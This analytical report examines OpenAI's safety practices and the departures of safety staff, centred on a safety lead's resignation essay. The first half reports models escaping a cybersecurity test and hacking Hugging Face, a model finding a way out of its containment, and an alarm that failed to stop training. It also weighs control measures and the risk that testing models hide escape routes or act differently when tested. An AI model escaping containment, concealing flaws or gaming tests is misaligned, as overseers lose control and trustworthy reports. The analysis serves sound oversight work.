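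The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step. If a failure is permanent, the company cannot use what it learned to fix it. Robinson quoted a warning about an irreversible loss of control by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. The third step is also the hardest to support with evidence, because no such failure has happened yet.

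Robinson could point to a smaller failure that OpenAI had not prevented from happening again. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its security, but the new defenses soon failed too. 新智元 reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and that someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

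This was probably the incident that led OpenAI to pause training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's August rules gave staff at most an hour to dismiss an alarm or pause the run. If those rules applied, and nobody had mistakenly dismissed the alarm, OpenAI stopped the run at least an hour and a half late.

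The July models escaped during a cybersecurity test, and the later failure occurred during training, so neither resulted from releasing a model to the public too early. Robinson's evidence is therefore stronger against trial and error inside the laboratory than against releasing products in steps. The two are connected, though, because engineers rushing to finish the next model have less time to secure the systems they train it on.

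Robinson did not blame his colleagues, whom he described as smart, hardworking people who tried to make good choices. But he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next," it was failing to take the care he thought necessary, and that the constant sprint left his colleagues few chances to consider major changes. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his opinion that AI companies in general were not being "nearly careful enough".

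### What nuclear plants and airports do differently

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like a nuclear power plant or a busy airport, with several layers of backup and planning slow and careful enough that no one person's error could cause a catastrophe (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that AI companies did not know how to work this way, "but other people do".

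Redundancy, in engineering, means having several safeguards, each of which can prevent an accident if the others fail. An AI company might train a model in a closed environment, monitor it with separate software, and have a third system that can cut off its computing power. If each safeguard failed once in a hundred dangerous situations, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million.

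In practice, failures are often related. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and then a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. At an AI company, a single wrong setting could disable both the closed environment and the software that monitors it. According to 新智元, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally turned off its own safeguards through a configuration error. A second, separate safeguard should catch that kind of mistake.

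A capable model can look for weaknesses in the barriers around it, a problem that nuclear engineers do not face with a reactor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery that the closed environment had flaws and that the AI had found a creative way out of it, according to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. A model that can find one flaw may be able to find the next, so three barriers built with similar software may be little safer than one. Redundancy would help an AI company more if the layers were of different kinds, such as a missing network connection, a monitoring program and a person with the authority to stop the run.

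### Which practices would transfer

Automatic shutdown would be among the easiest practices to copy. When instruments at a nuclear plant detect certain dangerous conditions, the reactor shuts itself down and the operators investigate afterward. An AI company could likewise have training stop automatically after a serious alarm. A false alarm would waste some time and computing power, but the company could usually restart the run from a saved copy of the model. If OpenAI had done this in the case Robinson described, the model would not have kept running for two and a half hours.

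Hiring experienced people would also be fairly easy. According to 新智元, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing a reactor from melting down or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. He could have missed some in a company of about 4,000 people, but he had worked on its main safety policy and 12 safety reports, and would probably have met such people if they had much influence on that work.

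Certification would be harder to copy. Regulators can approve an aircraft design that airlines then fly for decades, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. Engineers also know enough physics to calculate much of what a reactor will do in an emergency, which nobody can do for a large AI model. Habits such as reporting near misses and having a second person check a dangerous operation would therefore transfer better than a formal certificate that a model is safe.

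Robinson seems to have recognized that borrowed methods would not be enough. He also proposed that companies develop new science before they build much more capable systems, so that they can be sure a model will make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to Reuters, he warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment.

This is a much bigger demand than hiring some nuclear engineers. The work could take years, and a company that accepted the condition could not build markedly stronger models in the meantime. It is also hard to know when the science would be good enough. Researchers have to observe a model in some way to learn how it behaves unobserved, and a model that recognizes the test may behave well only for that reason.

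Marshall suspects that alignment is either very poorly defined or impossible, partly because human values are so complicated. If it is impossible, no company could ever meet Robinson's condition, and a temporary halt would become permanent. A government that wanted to use the proposal would need to replace the condition with one people could check, such as whether a model behaves the same way in tests it recognizes and tests it does not.

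Robinson's own work at OpenAI seems at odds with his proposals. The current Preparedness Framework appears to be the April 2025 version, which weakened earlier promises on independent audits and safety drills, both of which are routine at nuclear plants. Robinson was writing for OpenAI, which made the final decisions, so he may have disagreed with those changes. He may also have come to value such practices only later.

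### What defenders of iterative deployment can say

The main argument for releasing AI in steps is that people use products in ways their makers did not foresee. Before millions of people used ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI could not have estimated how many were becoming emotionally dependent on it. But testing can reveal some failures before a public release. Steven Adler estimated that OpenAI could have tested ChatGPT for excessive flattery for less than $10.

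The staged release of GPT-2, which Miles Brundage has defended, was a more cautious kind of iterative deployment. A company can release models in stages and still accept much of what Robinson says, as long as it waits for evidence before starting the next stage. The method becomes riskier if the company sets the next launch date before it has that evidence.

Aviation is also a less straightforward example because flying became safe partly through trial and error, as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their aircraft in response. Robinson's argument can still hold, because a crash can kill hundreds of people but does not stop the industry from repairing other aircraft. Developers might be unable to correct an AI system that copied itself or disabled important infrastructure.

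OpenAI can also argue that more capable models help prevent accidents. Brockman said the company had used Astra to find and help fix real weaknesses in its own systems. He also said that safety, alignment and ability were equally important requirements that developers had to work on at the same time. Robinson would put some of the safety research first. Brockman's approach makes sense if better models strengthen a company's defenses faster than they create new dangers. But the models in the July incident were good at finding weaknesses, an ability that can help attackers as well as defenders.

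Competition also gives OpenAI a reason not to act alone, since a company that adopted slow, expensive procedures might lose customers and staff to its rivals. Robinson concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the companies. In his interview with Klein, he called for government regulation like that for nuclear power and aviation.

This is consistent with his view that the problem was OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. A law can make a careful culture easier to maintain by requiring a company to employ qualified people, give them time and report its accidents, even though it cannot make people curious about what might go wrong or brave enough to tell their manager. Marshall supports this kind of regulation because he thinks governments should respond in much the same way whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the people building it are merely reckless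 and sloppy.

爱范儿 describes less sympathetic comments from other readers, suggesting that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. One commenter joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI to say what he liked about it. Readers might reasonably want to know about his shares, but owning them would not make his argument wrong. If he still owns any, he had a financial reason not to embarrass a company preparing to go public.

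### OpenAI's immediate reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The spokesperson added, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, the company also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

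OpenAI had some recent evidence for this. In the week the essay appeared, the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its own safety tests. This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI always rushes to the next launch, because the company found the problem and accepted a delay before the model reached the public. Sam Altman had also argued in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

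The September pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI stopped only after a model had reached the internet. Robinson would expect such a pause from a company that waits for a failure before improving its defenses. The reply also did not address his claim that OpenAI lacked people with experience in other dangerous industries.

### The measures of November 2026

In November OpenAI announced broader changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). They meet some of Robinson's points better than others.

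| Robinson's point | OpenAI's measure | How far it meets the point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds problems and then fixes them | Safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe | Largely, if reviewers are willing to reject a weak one |
| One mistake should not lead to disaster | No live internet access during frontier training; OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment | Largely, but only for training |
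| An alarm did not stop a model | A central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order | Partly, because the order still has to come |
| Launches leave too little time for care | A review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release | Partly, depending on how long reviewers have |
| Few colleagues had experience in other dangerous industries | None of these | Not met |
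| New alignment science should come before much stronger models | None of these | Not met |

Safety cases come closest to what he asked for, because other dangerous industries already use them. Operators of British nuclear plants, for example, have to write them. They also shift the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who must first explain why doing so is safe. Without a safety case, a company may continue unless a tester finds a danger.

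Suppose OpenAI wants to show that a model in training cannot reach the internet. Its evidence might be that the computers have no outside connection and that another model tried for two weeks to escape and failed. A reviewer could ask whether engineers ever connect a laptop to those computers for repairs. The review is useful only if the reviewer knows enough to ask this and can delay the training run until someone answers. A team under pressure could also write a safety case to justify a decision it had already made, so Robinson's complaint about culture would still matter.

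OpenAI had already argued for safety cases in September, before Robinson published his essay on why he left, so it probably did not get the idea from the essay.

The 35-second limit and the two-and-a-half-hour delay cover different periods. OpenAI counts the 35 seconds from when the order is given. In the incident Robinson described, the delay came between the alarm and the decision to stop. A faster switch would have saved little time unless the alarm could operate it or the staff on duty had clear instructions to use it immediately.

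Using strong models to test the containment has a similar weakness. They can probably try more methods of escape than a human team could, but finding no way out is reassuring only if they are really trying. If a model found a way out and did not report it, OpenAI might conclude that its defenses were sound. People would need to check the tests periodically, perhaps by planting a known flaw to see whether the models report it.

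Reviewing a model before staff can use it addresses a concern Brundage raised when he left in 2024. A model can do harm through internal use even if it is never released as a product, particularly if employees give it access to their files and accounts. The ban on live internet access covers frontier training, so it would not by itself protect against a model that staff use for ordinary work.

Altman did not consider containment solved. The show notes for *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, his interview with Cheeky Pint (2026) published on October 29, list the containment of superhuman models among the subjects he discussed and call it an "unsolved safety dilemma". Robinson wanted the science to come first for a similar reason. OpenAI chose to keep developing its models while it worked on the problem.

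The four outside groups that began assessing OpenAI's safeguards from inside the company in November could help find weaknesses in its new defenses. But they are there with OpenAI's permission, and Robinson wanted regulation that a company could not decline.

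## Whether the pattern of departures changed after the recapitalization

David Robinson was the most recent of 17 named people known to have left OpenAI's policy, safety, ethics and economic research staff between October 2024 and November 2026. Six left in the 13 months to the end of October 2025, when OpenAI completed its recapitalization, and 11 left in the next 13 months. The increase is less striking than it looks because OpenAI dismissed four of the 11 and had many more employees by then, and because fewer of the later leavers cited an objection to the company as a reason for leaving.

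### The exits in order

The table also lists reassignments, which do not count toward the totals.

| Date | Person | Field | Seniority | Form | Stated reason | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness staff | Policy research | Various | Reassignment | OpenAI closed the team | Other OpenAI teams |
| October 25, 2024 | Miles Brundage | AGI readiness | Team head | Resignation | Independence; limits on publishing | AVERI |
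| November 13, 2024 | Richard Ngo | Governance | Researcher | Resignation | Unanswered questions about the past year | Independent research |
| November 15, 2024 | Lilian Weng | Research and safety | Vice president | Resignation | A fresh start | Thinking Machines, then OpenAI again |
| Mid-November 2024 | Steven Adler | AGI readiness | Researcher | Resignation | None | Independent research |
| End of November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy research | Team head | Resignation | Closure of AGI Readiness; unsettling changes | Eleos AI Research |
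| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Preparedness | Team head | Reassignment | Wanted technical work | OpenAI's healthcare work, then recruiting |
| September 2025 | Tom Cunningham | Economics | Researcher | Resignation | Tension between research and advocacy | METR |
| End of 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Model policy | Team head | Resignation | None | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | Product policy | Vice president | Dismissal | OpenAI alleged sex discrimination, which she denies | Not reported |
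| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment's seven staff | OpenAI's mission | Various | Reassignment | OpenAI closed the team | Other OpenAI jobs |
| February 9, 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Economics | Researcher | Resignation | Advertising in ChatGPT | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal | Safety | Former team head | Presumed resignation | None | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Ethics | Ethics lead | Presumed resignation | None | Not reported |
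| July 24, 2026 | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI's mission | Chief futurist | Resignation | No particular reason | Plans to work outside the major labs |
| End of July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Safety Systems | Team head | Resignation | None | Not reported |
| By August 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Preparedness | Team head | Reassignment | None | Self-improving AI, at OpenAI |
| By October 2, 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Safety | Researchers | Dismissal | OpenAI alleged a breach of trust, which they dispute | Not reported |
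| Announced October 3, 2026 | David Robinson | Safety reports | Team head | Resignation | Trial and error had become too dangerous | Not reported |

Achiam's plans come from AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, a summary of WIRED's report on his exit.

Reassignments followed much the same course in both periods. In each, OpenAI closed one team and moved a head of Preparedness to another job.

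The totals exclude a second economist, whom WIRED did not name and who left sometime in 2025. They also exclude Girish Sastry and Neil Chowdhury, who signed the former employees' court brief but whose departure dates are unclear.

### Three ways to count

| | October 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exits | 6 | 11 |
| Voluntary exits | 6 | 7 |
| Exits in which the person gave an objection to OpenAI as a reason | 4 | 2 |

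Total departures rose by 83%, but voluntary exits rose only from six to seven. That count includes Agarwal and Bakalar, although neither they nor OpenAI publicly explained how they came to leave. If the company pushed both of them out, voluntary exits fell to five.

Dismissals account for four of the five extra departures. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone from these teams in the earlier period. But the four dismissals came from two separate disputes, one with Beiermeister and one with the three researchers, so they are weak evidence of a new policy.

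Before the recapitalization, Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Cunningham all gave an objection to OpenAI as a reason for leaving. Brundage's objection was the mildest, since he thought some limits on publishing were reasonable. After the recapitalization, only Hitzig and Robinson gave an objection as a reason.

This result depends heavily on the definition. The count of two cases after the recapitalization excludes the three dismissed researchers, who accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety but did not choose to leave. Including them would make five cases, and adding Beiermeister, who had opposed adult mode, would make six. The narrower definition is better for judging why people leave, and the wider one for judging how much conflict there was.

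Chance could also have produced the difference in total exits. If the 17 exits were independent and each was equally likely to fall in either period, 11 or more would fall in the later one about one time in six. People also tend to leave in groups, which makes uneven splits more common.

The comparison also depends on its starting date. Five of the six earlier exits took place within about five weeks in the autumn of 2024. If the comparison began that December, Cunningham would be the only named person to leave in the 11 months before the recapitalization, and the later departures would look like a sharp increase. If it began in April 2024, it would include at least 11 more people, among them Jan Leike, John Schulman and the others whom Goldman named that August. OpenAI would then have lost at least 17 people in the 19 months before the recapitalization and 11 in the 13 months after it, or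 about 0.9 a month in both periods.

### The effect of OpenAI's growth

OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees in September 2024, 80% of whom had joined after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI, Still Haunted by Its Chaotic Past, Is Trying to Grow Up*. The Information reported more than 3,000 employees in late November 2025. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. In July, The Information still put the total at roughly 4,500.

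These figures suggest an average of about 2,350 employees in the earlier period, halfway between 1,700 and 3,000. The average for the later period was about 4,200, assuming that OpenAI grew steadily until March and then stayed at 4,500. The number of exits per 1,000 employees was therefore:

- Before: 6 ÷ 2,350 × 1,000 = 2.6
- After: 11 ÷ 4,200 × 1,000 = 2.6

The increase disappears when exits are measured relative to headcount. Voluntary exits fell from 2.6 to 1.7 per 1,000 employees, and exits over an objection fell from 1.7 to 0.5. If OpenAI kept hiring quickly after July, the actual later rates were even lower.

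The headcounts are rough, however. The press has also reported a figure of about 4,000 employees for 2025. If OpenAI had reached 4,000 by that November, the rate for all exits rose by almost a fifth, from 2.1 to 2.5. Outside estimates differ even more. SQ Magazine, a website that compiles statistics, lists both 2,659 and 6,400 employees for July 2025.

A larger problem is that most OpenAI employees work in jobs this list doesn't cover, and the jobs it does cover may have grown more slowly than the company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's new recruits would mostly work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Suppose 150 people worked in the relevant jobs before the recapitalization, so that six exits were 4% of them. If that group had grown as fast as the company, to 268, then 11 exits would also be 4%. If it had grown only to 180, they would be 6%. Dividing by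 the whole company's headcount may therefore hide a real increase in the departure rate.

One useful figure for ordinary turnover at OpenAI comes from Sherwood News, which had a data company check what became of the 702 employees who signed the November 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman. By September 2024, 41 had left, or about 6%. At that pace, a group of 80 people, roughly the size of Safety Systems in late 2024, would lose six in 13 months. Six exits spread over several teams were therefore not unusual in number, though the signers may have been less likely to leave than other employees.

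Many of those who left were senior, which a turnover rate does not capture. Three of the six people who left earlier ran a team or were vice presidents. Seven of the 11 who left later held or had recently held a leadership role, and four of those seven left in the same month.

### What people objected to

The subject of the complaints changed more clearly than their number. Before the recapitalization, people objected mainly to what OpenAI let them study and publish, or did not trust its leaders. Afterward, Hitzig objected to the advertisements in ChatGPT, and Robinson objected to how OpenAI prevented accidents while training and testing its models.

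Much of this change follows from what the company was doing. Nobody could resign over advertisements in 2024 because there were none, and Robinson's best examples were incidents from the summer and autumn of 2026. The later period includes only two objections, so one more resignation of a different kind would change the pattern considerably.

The older complaints also persisted. According to Fortune (2025), Leike said in May 2024 that safety had lost out to products, and he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders before he left. More than two years later, Robinson similarly described a company sprinting between launches. Korbak's account of his dismissal, which concerns his contact with METR, resembles the earlier disputes over publishing. In both cases, staff disagreed with the company about what they should tell outsiders.

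### Caitlin Kalinowski and other borderline cases

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned on March 7, 2026, over the company's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. She had joined from Meta in November 2024. In a post quoted by Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026), she wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

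Her complaint was mostly about how OpenAI made the decision. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she called it a "governance concern first and foremost", and AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company had rushed the announcement before defining its guardrails. This helps explain why she left even though OpenAI had tightened the contract's limits on domestic surveillance a few days earlier, since the new limits did not change how the company had agreed to the original contract. OpenAI replied that the agreement prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

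Several outlets overstated her role. The Decoder (2026) first called her OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief, then issued a correction saying that she was not a researcher and that others ran the robotics and consumer hardware divisions.

Kalinowski is not in the table because she built hardware. Including her would raise the later figures to 12 exits, eight of them voluntary and three over an objection, but would not reverse any of the comparisons. Jerry Tworek, who left in January 2026 to do research that he found hard to do at OpenAI, is a similar case. If both were included, the later period would have four exits over an objection, the same number as the earlier period.

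But adding people from the rest of the company only when they objected would make objections seem far more common than they were. OpenAI has thousands of engineers and salespeople, and many of them presumably left without complaint.

### Who arrived

OpenAI also hired people for safety and ethics work, including Scandinaro and Bakalar, and Weng returned in July 2026. By August, Bakalar had left and Scandinaro had changed jobs.

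The best-known newcomer was Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

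Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so he now has a say in whether OpenAI releases a model. He had warned of an irreversible loss of human control and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this danger to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Brundage and Robinson had expressed similar worries, but as employees they could only advise.

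Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes Christiano as a director of both the company and the nonprofit, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. As part of the recapitalization, OpenAI had promised that within a year it would give the Foundation a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Because Christiano is an observer there, he seems to fulfill that promise, about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment is easier to connect with the recapitalization than any of the 11 exits is.

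Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) noted criticism that AI companies hire government officials to influence regulation. Christiano appears to be keeping his government advisory post, since the Foundation said he would recuse himself there from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but the government loses his help in testing models.

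A director who attends meetings cannot replace 11 people who worked on these problems every day. But the real number of arrivals is surely far higher than the four or five known, because the hiring of a risk tester usually doesn't make news the way a resignation letter does.

### What could explain the changes

Nobody in the table gave the recapitalization as a reason for leaving. Its safety guarantees were most likely to reassure risk testers and safety researchers, but departures among people doing safety work rose from one (Weng) in the earlier period to six in the later one, three of whom OpenAI dismissed. Five people left other jobs in each period. The guarantees may have persuaded some safety staff to stay, but the list of departures contains no evidence of that.

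Decisions to leave are also hard to date. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun to consider quitting before the board crisis of November 2023, but he did not leave until April 2024. Achiam had also been thinking about leaving for a long time. Someone who left two months after the recapitalization could easily have made up their mind before it.

The timing of the departures matches share sales only loosely. Vallone and Hitzig left within about four months of the big sale in October 2025, and Robinson announced his exit about two months after the August 2026 buyback. But the four people who left in July did so nine months after one sale and just before the next. No public information shows whether any of these people sold shares.

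The planned stock market listing might have encouraged people to stay, since it would make their shares much easier to sell. OpenAI announced its filing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Four people still left the following month. The listing better explains why OpenAI was replacing its business leaders that summer, and some safety staff may have left because their colleagues were leaving.

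Something similar happened in 2024. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* noted that Brundage resigned a month after Murati and two other leaders announced their exits. Executives also left between these two waves. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counts at least 12 senior departures in 2025, when few of the people in the table left.

The incidents of 2026 clearly influenced Robinson, who wrote about them. They are less likely to explain Heidecke's exit, which became public a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). He might have known about problems before the public did, but he has not said so.

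Other AI companies also lost people. On the day Hitzig resigned, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, left and warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. OpenAI's recapitalization cannot explain why people left its rivals. People may have left all three companies because they feared what the technology could do, or because they could easily find another job.

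Press attention may explain much of the increase. Five of the six people who left before the recapitalization announced it themselves, and a reporter revealed Cunningham's exit. Of the eleven who left afterward, only Hitzig, Achiam and Robinson announced it themselves, and reporters revealed the other eight exits. Either journalists had become better at finding these exits or the people leaving had become quieter. The dismissed researchers argued that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, a claim OpenAI answered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. But the dismissals came too late for that fear to explain why so many people left quietly in July.

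AInauten argues that OpenAI can explain each exit on its own, but that the pattern is harder to ignore when the exits are considered together. Almost any company can explain its departures one by one, so a plausible reason for each is not very reassuring. But growth, two disputes that ended in dismissals, and closer reporting could together produce this pattern even if safety staff were no more likely to resign than before.

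The recapitalization may still have contributed indirectly to the departures, by making a stock market listing easier and so adding to the pressure to sell advertisements and release models quickly. Hitzig and Robinson objected to those activities. But OpenAI was already under pressure to earn money before October 2025, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved under its old structure.

### The missing numbers

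Even Adler's and Bakalar's exits took weeks to become public, so less prominent people could have left in either period without anyone outside OpenAI noticing. If reporters found every exit after the recapitalization but only half of those before it, there were 12 before and 11 after, so departures did not increase.

The exits of leaders are easy to miss too. Gizmodo published a timeline of OpenAI's safety leadership in July 2026 that omitted Weng.

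Team sizes are just as uncertain. The known figures for AGI safety staff, Safety Systems and Mission Alignment each cover only one date. There are no comparable public figures for Preparedness, model policy or economic research, or for Safety Systems after it merged with research. Without them, the share of safety staff who left cannot be calculated.

OpenAI could answer the question by publishing how many people worked in each of these areas at the start and end of every quarter, how many it hired, and how many resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other teams. It would not have to name anyone or give their reasons. The prospectus for its listing will probably include the total number of employees but is unlikely to break it down this far. California's attorney general could also ask for the figures at the office's quarterly meetings with company staff.
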